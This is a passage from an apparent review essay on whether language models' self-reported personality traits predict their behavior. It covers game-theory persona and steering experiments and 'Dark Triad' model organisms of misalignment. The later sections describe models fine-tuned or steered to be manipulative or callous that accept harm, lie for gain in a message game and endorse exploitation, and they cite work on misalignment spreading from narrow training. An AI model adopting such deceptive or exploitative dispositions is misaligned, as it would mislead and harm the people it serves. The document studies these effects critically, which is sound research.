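The combined figures hide large differences between tasks, partly because they include the word task, where the link is usually negative. On honesty alone, Qwen3 235B kept a correlation of 0.95 in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar figures, 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. The average of 0.53 therefore describes almost none of the models. For three of them, self-reported calibration matched the confidence ratings they gave in another conversation, but for most of the others it predicted those ratings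 poorly or not at all.

Even the honesty result is provisional, because its two strategies aren't opposites. A well-calibrated model can also keep its confidence stable, so Kocielnik and colleagues couldn't use the matched comparison to rule out a general tendency to endorse certain kinds of statement.

### The inverse result on implicit bias

In the word task, models that said they intended to sort words without bias sorted them in stereotyped ways. The correlation between stated intention and sorting was −0.59 when both were measured in one conversation and −0.66 when they were measured in separate ones, so priming can't explain the mismatch.

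Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it on an implicit test. On their account, assistant training taught the models to express opposition to bias but left the underlying associations in place. They don't claim that the stated intention causes the bias. The inversion was strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 and −0.95) and absent in Qwen3 235B (−0.01). They suggest heavier safety training may explain the difference, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

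The scoring could produce the same correlation without any such effort. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3. It then sorts the words with the same stereotyped bias every time, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore scores 0.2 for following the unbiased strategy and 0.8 for following the intuitive one. The higher rating goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1, even though the model's behavior never changed.

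The data fit this explanation well. Bias scores correlated at 0.98 between the two setups, and most models scored near the top of the bias scale in both. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched runs using the raw bias scores, the link with intention had a magnitude of only 0.16. The negative correlation is good evidence that the models' stated intentions were wrong, but poor evidence that a model with stronger intentions against bias is more biased.

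It's also unclear what the task measures in a language model. The text version has no reaction times, and a model may recognize the format and repeat pairings from descriptions of the test. A model could then fail the task without treating people differently in actual hiring or lending decisions.

### Steadier self-reports, same behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that temperature and random seeds gave the models no lasting identity that could link self-reports to behavior across conversations, so they repeated the experiment with 30 short character descriptions, including ones of a former Olympic discus thrower, a retired Saudi businessman and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

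The characters made self-reports more consistent, raising the correlation between intentions stated in different conversations from 0.53 to 0.67. But the correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations hardly improved. For sycophancy it moved from −0.07 to 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38, mostly because of declines in the three models where it had been highest. None of the nine models that lacked a clearly positive correlation gained one.

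This agrees with the earlier finding that agreeable personas changed self-reports far more than they changed sycophancy. But the characters were a weak way to change these behaviors. Being a discus thrower doesn't determine how often someone gives way in a moral argument, so a model has to invent an answer to the questionnaire and might invent a different one in the task. A description such as "you rarely change your mind under pressure" would be relevant to both. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a persona written for the task would make the model's questionnaire answers match its behavior.

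Trait fine-tuning could change both a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior, or only its answers. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by using Kocielnik and colleagues' design with a few changes.

### What a fair test of a trained model needs

The behavioral task needs its own conversation, with no questionnaire and no persona description before it. If the questionnaire came second in the same conversation, the model could read its own choices and describe itself to match. Separate conversations also resemble ordinary use, in which people rarely ask a model to rate its personality before they ask for help.

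The test should include questions about specific behavior alongside the Big Five questionnaire. For a game in which a model splits 100 points with another player who can refuse, a suitable question would be "How many points do you intend to offer the other player?" An intended offer of 60 points can be compared directly with an actual offer of 45, unlike an agreeableness rating of 4 out of 5. The Big Five questionnaire is still useful for checking whether the training changed the self-description it targeted.

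A questionnaire item about a specific act should predict that act, while a broad trait score should predict an average over many different acts. One game is therefore enough to test a stated intention about that game, though the researcher should repeat it with different sums and partners. Testing agreeableness requires several kinds of situation, such as bargaining, helping, giving criticism and responding to an insult. If ten such acts correlate with one another at 0.40, the aggregation formula given earlier implies that averaging them would raise a correlation of 0.12 between the trait score and a single act to about 0.18.

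The researcher also needs the original model for comparison. If a trained model says it will offer 60 points but offers 50, the training may have raised both numbers, raised only the first, or changed neither. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Copy | Intended offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for high agreeableness | 60 | 49 |
| Original | 50 | 48 |
| Trained for low agreeableness | 30 | 47 |

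The two trained copies differ by 30 points in their stated offers but by only 2 points in their actual offers. Training has changed the self-description far more than the behavior, even though the copies rank in the same order on both. The correlation between stated and actual offers across the three copies would be about 0.98, which would hide this difference in size. A researcher who tested only the high copy could also have attributed the whole 11-point gap to training, although the original model already overstated its offer by 2 points.

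As with the questionnaire scores, the comparison should also include a copy of the model trained on similar text that expresses no particular trait, and it should cover more than one training run.

If both columns moved by similar amounts in separate conversations, priming couldn't be the reason. A common cause would be the most natural explanation, but the model could also have learned the two changes separately, for example from training dialogues that contained both generous self-descriptions and generous offers. To rule that out, a researcher would have to train the model on one kind of output and test it on the other.

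## Cooperation games and negotiation

Agreeable personas change how language models play cooperation games far more than they change how sycophantic the models are. In one experiment, GPT-5 stopped cooperating altogether when its instructions set its agreeableness to the minimum. But the instructions also described it as competitive and self-interested, so it may simply have followed them.

Nearly all experiments on how traits affect a model's play in cooperation and negotiation games use prompting or steering. Few appear to use trait fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their fine-tuned models on questionnaires, generated dialogue and reasoning problems, but not on games.

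### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows a common set of payoffs, in points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for them | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 for you, 1 for them |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3 each. In the iterated version, the same players meet for several rounds and remember earlier choices, so each can reward or punish the other.

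Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous choice. An agreeable player who always cooperates and a disagreeable player who always defects each play five rounds against it.

| Round | Opponent facing the agreeable player | Agreeable player's points | Opponent facing the disagreeable player | Disagreeable player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
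| 1 | Cooperates | 3 | Cooperates | 5 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 3 | Defects | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | 3 | Defects | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates | 3 | Defects | 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates | 3 | Defects | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | | 9 |

Against an opponent who always defects, the agreeable player would get 0 points and the disagreeable player 5.

The best score against tit-for-tat is 17, which a player gets by cooperating four times and defecting in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond. Even a player who cared only about points would therefore mostly cooperate, so cooperation with a cooperative partner is weak evidence of agreeableness. A player's response to defection is more informative.

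### Steering a model toward agreeableness

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used activation steering to measure such responses in Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, they gave the model pairs of prompts that began "Your personality is 100%" or "0%" of the trait, and extracted the main direction in which its activations differed. During the game, they added that direction to the activations in the model's middle layers and included no persona in the input.

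Each game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs in years of prison. Each player got 1 year if both cooperated and 3 years if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 5 years and the other got none. In some games, the players first announced a move but could then choose the other one. This setup is similar to sender–receiver tasks, in which one player can profit by misinforming another, but simpler. The table shows median rates.

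| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered toward high agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates when a random opponent returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects after a random opponent defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Announces one move and plays the other | 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

When two agreeable copies played each other, they served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered copies. The largest possible reduction is 67%, from 6 years per round to 2, so the agreeable pair must have cooperated in nearly every round. But agreeable copies served more years than opponents that exploited them.

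These large changes may not be specific to agreeableness. Steering toward conscientiousness or openness also reduced the median rate of defection against a constant cooperator to zero, and conscientiousness steering cut lying to 0.10 or 0.20. Conscientiousness doesn't predict prosocial choices in people. Each steering direction came from comparing 100% of a desirable quality with 0%, so all three may contain a general push toward good behavior. Steering toward a desirable quality unrelated to cooperation, such as tidiness, would test this.

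The main results also come from a single model. Without steering, median cooperation was 0.70 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 in Gemma 2 9B, so the same steering could have much more room to raise cooperation in Gemma than in Llama.

### Telling a model its trait scores

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) steered personality with prompts. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory 20 times each. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, with 100 games per condition. In some conditions, the prompt included the model's own average trait scores.

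Those scores made GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperate more with opponents who defected constantly or at random, which lowered their payoffs. GPT-5 changed more selectively. Without the scores, it often defected in the last round, as a player seeking points would. With them, it cooperated almost 100% of the time with the three strategies that cooperate or reciprocate, but its cooperation with constant defectors barely increased.

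Sakai and colleagues next set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at the measured averages. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. At 5, GPT-4o cooperated so often with defectors that it earned its lowest average payoff, while GPT-5 was harder to exploit.

The drop to zero is much larger than the human evidence would predict. In the human data Sakai and colleagues cite, agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.72 points, so lowering GPT-5's score from the measured 4.27 to 1 is a change of about 4.5 SD. Given the correlation of 0.07 in humans between agreeableness and cooperation in social dilemmas, a change that large would lower cooperation by about 16 percentage points if people cooperated half the time. GPT-5's cooperation against the reciprocating opponents fell by almost 100 percentage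 points.

Constant defection was also a poor way to collect as many points as possible, which was the goal given in the rest of the prompt. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. A competitive person would probably notice the retaliation and try cooperating. The models seem to have acted out an extreme description even when doing so lowered their scores.

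### Personality types and invented characters

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, prompted Llama 3.2 3B to adopt each of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or categories. Each pair of types played a 20-round game ten times. Cooperation varied most with the Thinking versus Feeling category, which contrasts impersonal analysis with concern for harmony. Feeling types cooperated 76.4% of the time and Thinking types 21.7%. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts (51.8% versus 46.2%).

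Players could see each other's personality type, which probably affected the results. If each type had cooperated at its own fixed rate, whoever the opponent was, Thinking types would have averaged about 53 points per game and Feeling types about 36. The actual averages were 45.5 and 41.2, so players must have cooperated less with Thinking types than with Feeling types. In a separate test, Qiu found that players with no persona treated opponents according to stereotypes about the opponents' labels.

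Removing the history of earlier rounds left overall cooperation at about 49%. This is surprising because cooperation in this game is supposed to depend on what the other player did, though individual players may still have used the history in ways that canceled out. Qiu concludes that the personality prompts influenced play more than reciprocity did.

The differences between Thinking and Feeling types also appeared in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and they persisted when Qiu replaced the descriptions with official Myers-Briggs text. In a network of 50 players, giving the best-connected 10% a sociable, harmony-seeking type raised cooperation from 43.8% to 67.5%, while a commanding, goal-driven type lowered it to 28.0%.

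Leon and colleagues used characters with short life stories instead of trait scores. Their game, Split or Steal, has the payoffs in the table above, but the players talk before each choice. Four open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 e4b) played 20 characters in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt. One character "believes the best in people" and another is a car salesman who always thinks of profit.

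Both players chose Split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, and self-interested ones exploited their partner more often. But Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, even though a quarter of the characters were in the self-interested group. Life stories that only imply selfishness seem to have had much less effect than Sakai and colleagues' explicit descriptions, though the models, language and conversations also differed.

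The least cooperative group, which Leon and colleagues call "analytical", contains only two characters. Claude Opus 4.6 had classified both as high in openness, which in people is associated with slightly more prosocial behavior. One of them, however, prefers risky, high rewards to safety, which is a simpler explanation for stealing. The partner also had no set strategy, and Ministral often revealed its choice at the end of its message, so some of the cooperation may have been due to the partner's replies.

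### A refund dispute and a museum fire

Negotiation adds proposals and counterproposals to the choice between cooperating and refusing. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* had a model with a personality prompt talk to a copy without one. In one task, the model with the prompt played a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In another, the two started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a fire. The table shows how often they agreed.

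| Trait in the prompt | Refund: high | Refund: low | Artworks: high | Artworks: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which would fit ten conversations per condition. If so, the agreeable buyers made two deals and the disagreeable buyers none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest difference is for neuroticism in the artwork task, where anxious personas agreed more often than calm ones. With ten conversations each, its p-value would be about 0.02, which is weak evidence given ten comparisons.

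Concessions show the effect of agreeableness more clearly. By the last turns, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund they first requested, compared with less than 10% for disagreeable buyers. Even so, the agreeable buyers failed to reach a deal 80% of the time.

The artwork task measured concession as the total number of places items moved from their original ranks. The score runs from 0 for no change to 12 for full acceptance of the partner's order, and any compromise equally far from both orders scores at least 6. Agreeable personas scored 6 to 7, about halfway, while disagreeable ones scored below 3. Personas high and low in openness showed a similar difference.

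The same experiment compared the personas' language in these two tasks and in two other settings, small talk and conversations with someone upset. Agreeable personas used more positive emotion words than disagreeable ones, at about 10.3% versus 4.6%, and these percentages were almost the same in all four settings, from friendly small talk to the angry refund dispute. By contrast, ratings from a language model that was told the task differed more clearly between personas in small talk and the artwork task than in the refund dispute.

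Personas listed as high in neuroticism used fewer negative emotion words than those listed as low (2.5% versus 4.3% in small talk). The paper describes this as matching the human pattern, but neurotic people use more such words, so the labels may be swapped.

### Whether the prompt already names the strategy

Many of these prompts nearly tell the model which move to make. Sakai and colleagues' prompt describes the model as "highly cooperative and trusting" for agreeableness scores of 4.5 or more, and as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" for scores of 1.5 or less. One available move is "Cooperate". The descriptions of the other four traits mention neither cooperation nor self-interest, which may be why those traits had little effect.

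Even the condition that uses the models' own scores has this problem, because all three models scored about 4.2 or 4.3 for agreeableness, and the prompt describes a model at that level as "generally cooperative and trusting". The resulting rise in cooperation therefore doesn't show that a model's self-reported trait influences its choices.

The same overlap appears elsewhere. The agreeable prompt in the refund experiment includes "cooperative". In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), a model whose prompt includes "You never take advantage of others" decides how much of $100 to share with a coworker. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe this kind of test more plainly, asking whether GPT-3.5 can act on instructions to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in economic games.

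*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) provides the best test of prompt wording. A buyer and a seller with the same personality prompt bargained over a consumer product. The usual prompt for low agreeableness consists of seven adjectives, including "very unkind", "very uncooperative" and "very selfish". A milder version describes someone "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" who prefers efficiency to diplomacy. The table shows how often the two sides agreed on a price in 100 negotiations per condition.

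| Model | No personality | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Milder wording of low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The milder wording still produced about 60% to 70% of the drop in agreement. Claude's drop would be larger with the 40% baseline given in another of the paper's tables. Hostile adjectives therefore exaggerate the effect but don't fully explain it. However, the milder prompt isn't neutral, because being "skeptical of consensus" is close to an instruction not to agree.

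Keluskar and colleagues also checked whether the disagreeable agents were simply refusing to make deals. They told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o moved from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations with the disagreeable prompt and 63% with the instruction never to accept. For Claude, the figures were 36% and 0%. DeepSeek moved less often with the disagreeable prompt (47%) than with the instruction never to accept (87%). The disagreeable prompt therefore did more than block acceptance, but its effect on bargaining depended on the model.

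The effect also depended on the task. In teams of three agents writing software, the disagreeable adjectives raised the share of classified contributions that were disagreements from almost none to about half in Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3. Yet of the four models tested, only Grok-3 completed significantly fewer project milestones. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this is because code has to meet formal requirements regardless of how the team talks.

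The prompts affected open-ended research teams more. The number of milestones GPT-4o reached fell from 10.5 to 3.5 with the hostile adjectives, but only to 8.9 with the milder wording. Claude's number hardly changed with the hostile adjectives. A prompt can therefore greatly change how agents talk without changing the results of their work, even if the same prompt prevents almost every deal in a price negotiation.

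### Textbook games, new payoffs and disguised stories

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most widely discussed games, so a model may recall standard advice instead of working out what to do. Ong and colleagues name the game in their prompt, and in one of their sample answers, the model steered toward conscientiousness defends always cooperating as a known strategy for iterated prisoner's dilemmas. Recalled advice alone can't explain why steering changed the choices, but an agreeable model might choose different textbook advice from a disagreeable one.

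In *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) gave Llama-2-13B a short personality description and had it choose between "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", hiding the real names of the game and its moves. They simulated populations in which descriptions that earned more points became more common, while the model occasionally reworded them to be more cooperative or more selfish.

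The model's choices still followed the descriptions. Players whose descriptions included "warmhearted" cooperated 92% of the time, even though the word doesn't refer to a move. But each word's score was based on whole descriptions, which often included other clues. "Golden" was among the words most associated with exploiting a cooperator, presumably because of the words around it. Suzuki and Arita also didn't run a version with the usual labels, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the labels matter.

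For models without an induced trait, the evidence on whether wording affects play is mixed. Akata, Schulz and colleagues report in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that the models' habits were stable across robustness checks. Leon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Proverbio and others in which play depended on both the payoffs and the language, with more cooperation in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. Neither result shows whether an agreeable persona would still affect play if the game were presented with a different story.

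The payoffs in the persona and steering experiments varied little. The index K is low when cooperating means giving up a lot and defecting is tempting. It is 0.40 in the games used by Sakai and colleagues, Qiu, and Leon and colleagues, and Ong and colleagues' prison terms give the same value, (3 − 1)/(5 − 0). Suzuki and Arita's payoffs give 0.60, but they used a different model and prompt. These experiments therefore can't show whether agreeableness matters more in models when K is low, as it does in people.

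Qiu also tested two other games. In the stag hunt, players do best by coordinating on a risky joint choice, and in the snowdrift game, each player prefers that the other do the work. Networks of neighboring players again did better than more random ones. This result is about how the players were connected, so it doesn't show that the difference between Thinking and Feeling types carried over to these games.

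A simple test would be to swap the labels, so that "Defect" is the move that helps both players and "Cooperate" is the one that exploits the other player. An agreeable model that understood the payoffs should then choose "Defect". If it kept choosing "Cooperate", it would be matching a word in its persona to a word in the game. The game could also be disguised as a story about two bakeries that share an oven and each decide every evening whether to clean it, with payoffs in the same proportions as in the original game.

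### Why cooperation changes when sycophancy and risk-taking don't

These results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, whose agreeable personas barely changed sycophancy and whose disciplined personas didn't significantly change risk-taking. Much of the difference comes from the prompts. An agreeable persona implies cooperation almost by definition, so the model only has to choose the move that fits the description. But it can't infer from "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" whether to abandon a moral judgment when a user objects, or from "disciplined" how many cards to turn over.

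Yang and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Their scenarios didn't name the traits, and persona prompts moved decisions only partway to the target. Leon and colleagues' life stories also left the models to infer the link to the game, and two of the four models cooperated almost regardless of the character.

The size of the personality change probably matters too. Sakai and colleagues found their strongest effect at the minimum level of agreeableness, while Han and colleagues tested no disagreeable persona. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Keluskar and colleagues' agreeable prompt nearly doubled how often GPT-4o and Claude reached deals.

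The success of persona prompts in games is weak evidence that trait fine-tuning would work there too, because a fine-tuned model tested without a persona has no description in its prompt to match to "Cooperate". Ong and colleagues' steering experiment gives more reason to expect an effect, since their model had no persona description either. But they derived the steering directions from prompts that named the traits, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to apply what it learned from dialogue to the game. The most informative test would train a model on dialogues that contain no bargaining or sharing, then have it play a game with neutrally named moves against an opponent who sometimes defects.

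## Models trained on questionnaire answers and tested on choices

Training a model on a few dozen questionnaire answers can change its choices. In the main experiment, models trained to answer like a manipulative or callous person accepted harm to others about twice as often in one set of moral dilemmas. But the dilemmas were similar in form to the training items, and a general shift toward bad answers would produce similar results. Better-controlled experiments suggest that training on self-descriptions can change specific choices, though not reliably.

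### Dark traits in 318 people

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied three traits that psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation). They first recruited 318 people online to get a human pattern for comparison. The participants filled in the 27-item Short Dark Triad inventory and a questionnaire about empathy. They also did two risk-taking tasks, a strategy game about seizing computer resources, 20 moral dilemmas and a message game.

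In the message game, the participant knows what two options pay and sends a message to someone who doesn't. In three rounds, a lie earns the sender more and the receiver less. In the other three, the truth helps the receiver and costs the sender little or nothing.

Ten of the dilemmas are "incongruent", meaning that harming someone would achieve a greater good, so a moral theory based on consequences supports the harm and one based on duties rejects it. The other ten, called "congruent", have the same structure, but the harm achieves so little that both theories reject it.

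Behavior was only weakly related to the traits. Lulla and colleagues put all their measures on a common scale and fitted regressions that drop predictors adding little. For the overall dark triad score, the largest coefficient was −0.25, for part of the empathy questionnaire, while no behavioral task's coefficient exceeded 0.05. The clearest behavioral link was between Machiavellianism and accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas (0.13). Lying for gain predicted narcissism (0.09), but that regression predicted new participants' scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone (R² = −0.09). The regression for psychopathy dropped every behavioral task.

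### Fifty-six trained models

Lulla and colleagues then used SFT on seven models: Llama 3.3 70B, versions 2.0 and 2.5 of Gemini Flash, and the full-size and mini versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each training example paired an item from an established questionnaire with strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever indicated more of the trait. There were 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items for the GPT models. They trained three versions of each model on one trait each, and a fourth on all three sets of items.

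Half the answers in each set expressed agreement and half disagreement, so a model couldn't learn the trait by always agreeing. Four "light" versions were trained on the opposite answers, bringing the total to 56 trained models.

Each model took the tests five times. None of the items in the Short Dark Triad had appeared in training. The table shows averages for the untrained models and the dark versions, with inventory scores from 1 to 5.

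| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Harm accepted, congruent | Harm accepted, incongruent | Lies for gain, out of 3 | Honest messages, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| All three traits | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
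| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |

Lulla and colleagues measured effects with η², the share of the variation between runs that the type of training explains. η² was 0.39 for congruent dilemmas, 0.52 for incongruent ones and 0.32 for lies, but only 0.05 for honest messages. These figures include the light versions, which described themselves as less dark than the untrained models did.

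Training on self-description therefore changed choices as well as self-reports. Han and colleagues' agreeable personas, by contrast, changed self-reports but hardly affected sycophancy.

### Whether training activated a persona

Lulla and colleagues conclude that language models already contain dark personas, learned from human writing, and that a little training activates them. They cite the change on tests the models hadn't been trained on and similarities between the models' results and the human results.

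The inventory scores don't show that models acquired the particular trait they were trained on. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, but so did the untrained models, so the changes from the untrained scores are more informative. Psychopathy scores rose most in every version, and they rose more after Machiavellianism training (1.70 points) than after psychopathy training (1.42). Many psychologists think the three traits share a "dark core", which would explain this overlap, but so would models simply learning to endorse what most people disapprove of.

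The similarity to people is also weaker than Lulla and colleagues suggest. They write that the psychopathy models, like people high in psychopathy, showed fewer distinct behaviors of this kind. But among the four dark versions, the psychopathy models had the second-highest rates of both accepting harm in congruent dilemmas and lying for gain.

The dilemmas allow a closer test, because Conway and Gawronski (2013), whose design Lulla and colleagues followed, used them to separate concern for consequences from a general reluctance to harm. If R_c and R_i are the shares of congruent and incongruent dilemmas in which someone rejects the harm, then

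concern for consequences: U = R_c − R_i

reluctance to harm: D = R_i / (1 − U).

For the untrained models, U is 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.27 and D is 0.504/0.727 = 0.69. Training on all three traits made the models much less reluctant to harm (D fell to 0.39) but left their sensitivity to what the harm achieved almost unchanged (U is 0.28). The Machiavellian models became less sensitive to it, with U falling to 0.17. This counts against Lulla and colleagues' explanation that these models' choices reflect strategic moral flexibility, because a strategist should pay more attention to whether harm serves a purpose.

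Some of the changes could also come from less consistent answers. A model that answered at random would, on average, accept harm in 50% of congruent dilemmas and lie in 1.5 of 3 rounds, and the dark versions are close to both figures. But random answers can't explain the rise in acceptance from about 50% to about 70% in the incongruent dilemmas.

The best evidence for a self-interested persona comes from the models trained on all three traits. They lied more when they gained by lying but stayed almost as honest when they had little or nothing to lose by telling the truth. A general shift toward bad answers should have reduced honesty in both situations, as it did in the narcissism models, which told 0.59 more lies for gain and sent 0.60 fewer honest messages.

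All these differences are uncertain because results varied widely. Harm acceptance in congruent dilemmas had a standard deviation of 22.4 points for the models trained on all three traits, compared with 8.5 for the untrained models. The significance tests treat repeated runs as independent, although the runs come from only seven base models. If five runs of one model were only as informative as a single run, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1 to 43 points for the 22-point increase and about −0.2 to 1.0 for the increase of 0.41 lies. Comparing each trained model with its own base model could narrow these intervals.

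### Tests that resemble the training items

The models were trained to give a fixed verdict on a statement, then tested on dilemmas and choices of messages, which they answered with a number. Some training items were about whether deceiving or using people is acceptable, so a model could treat a dilemma as one more questionnaire item. A dilemma is a hypothetical choice, one step from the inventory on the scale of outcomes set out at the start. The message game has payoffs, but the model makes a single choice and gets no reply.

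Lulla and colleagues left out the risk tasks and the strategy game, explaining that these require feedback after each move and had predicted the traits less well in people. A conversation can provide that feedback, as it did in the experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A bigger obstacle is that the trained models had become poor at following instructions because they had overfitted to short answers, so it would be hard to tell from them whether the trait affects advice or negotiation.

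The models also had a system prompt that told them to simulate personality profiles and to let their behavior reflect the traits in their earlier questionnaire answers, though it didn't name a trait. If the untrained models were tested without this prompt, the prompt could account for part of the difference between them and the trained models. Testing the trained models with an ordinary prompt would show whether their choices depend on this one.

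Studies of narrow training that makes models misbehave more broadly suggest that results depend on how closely the test resembles the training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that bad behavior usually carried over most when the test used the same kind of task as the training, and that changing the task reduced the behavior more than changing the topic did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some models misbehaved more when a prompt resembled their training data. Dark-trait training may therefore have smaller effects on tasks that look less like a questionnaire.

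### Exploitation and deception under steering

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied the same traits in Llama 3.3 70B using activation steering instead of training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. To find features linked to dark traits, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative character and as a kind one, then compared the activations. Answers that only stated strong agreement or disagreement, like those in the earlier training data, gave no useful contrast, so the model had to explain its answers in two or three sentences.

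They amplified the three features that best separated the two characters, which concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. For comparison, they tried three features whose text labels matched the traits, such as "Narcissistic", and a prompt describing a Machiavellian person. The five instruments were the Short Dark Triad, the empathy questionnaire, the moral dilemmas, the message game and 12 new vignettes about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity.

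| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Callousness | Vignettes | Harm accepted, congruent | Harm accepted, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features found by contrast | 3.31 | 3.73 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Same features, reversed | 2.51 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

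The features found by label raised the model's dark self-description without changing its answers to the vignettes. The features found by contrast changed both, raising the vignette score by 0.77 points on a 5-point scale. Berg and Lulla also report this increase as 10.62 standard deviations, which is so large because the five runs gave almost identical answers.

Steering with the contrast features only slightly lowered the model's self-reported ability to read emotions, from 3.92 to 3.50. In the vignettes, the model became more likely to report a colleague's error for personal advantage and to take credit for a team's work. But it still refused to let a colleague take the blame for its own mistake or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Its answers in the message game were the same in every condition. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception rely on separate mechanisms, and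 that safety training may have protected honesty in particular.

The message game is poor evidence for this. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option, so its choice didn't depend on who gained. The Machiavellian prompt didn't change its answers either, although the same prompt produced an average of 4.83 over the 12 vignette items, nearly the maximum. With an average that high, even the two deception items must have scored at least 3. The model was therefore willing to endorse deception in a vignette, but the message game couldn't detect this.

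Some forms of deception also increased under steering. The model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited, which Berg and Lulla classify as exploitation. In the dilemmas, it began to accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Exploitation increased more than the two deception items did, but two items are too few to show that the model handles deception separately.

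Two of these results weaken the evidence from the trained models. Acceptance of harm in the dilemmas rose even when Berg and Lulla reversed the dark features, so interference unrelated to dark traits might raise it too. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the seven models Lulla and colleagues trained. If it or others favored one option in the message game regardless of the payoffs, training could have changed the number of "lies" just by changing that preference.

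### Controls that would separate the explanations

One useful control is a model trained on the same questions with answers that express no new trait. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used one in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, where they trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey ratings of ten values, such as security and achievement. Each trained model learned to give one value the lowest rating and keep its usual ratings for the others. The control model trained on its usual ratings for all ten values, so any difference between the two came from the changed ratings.

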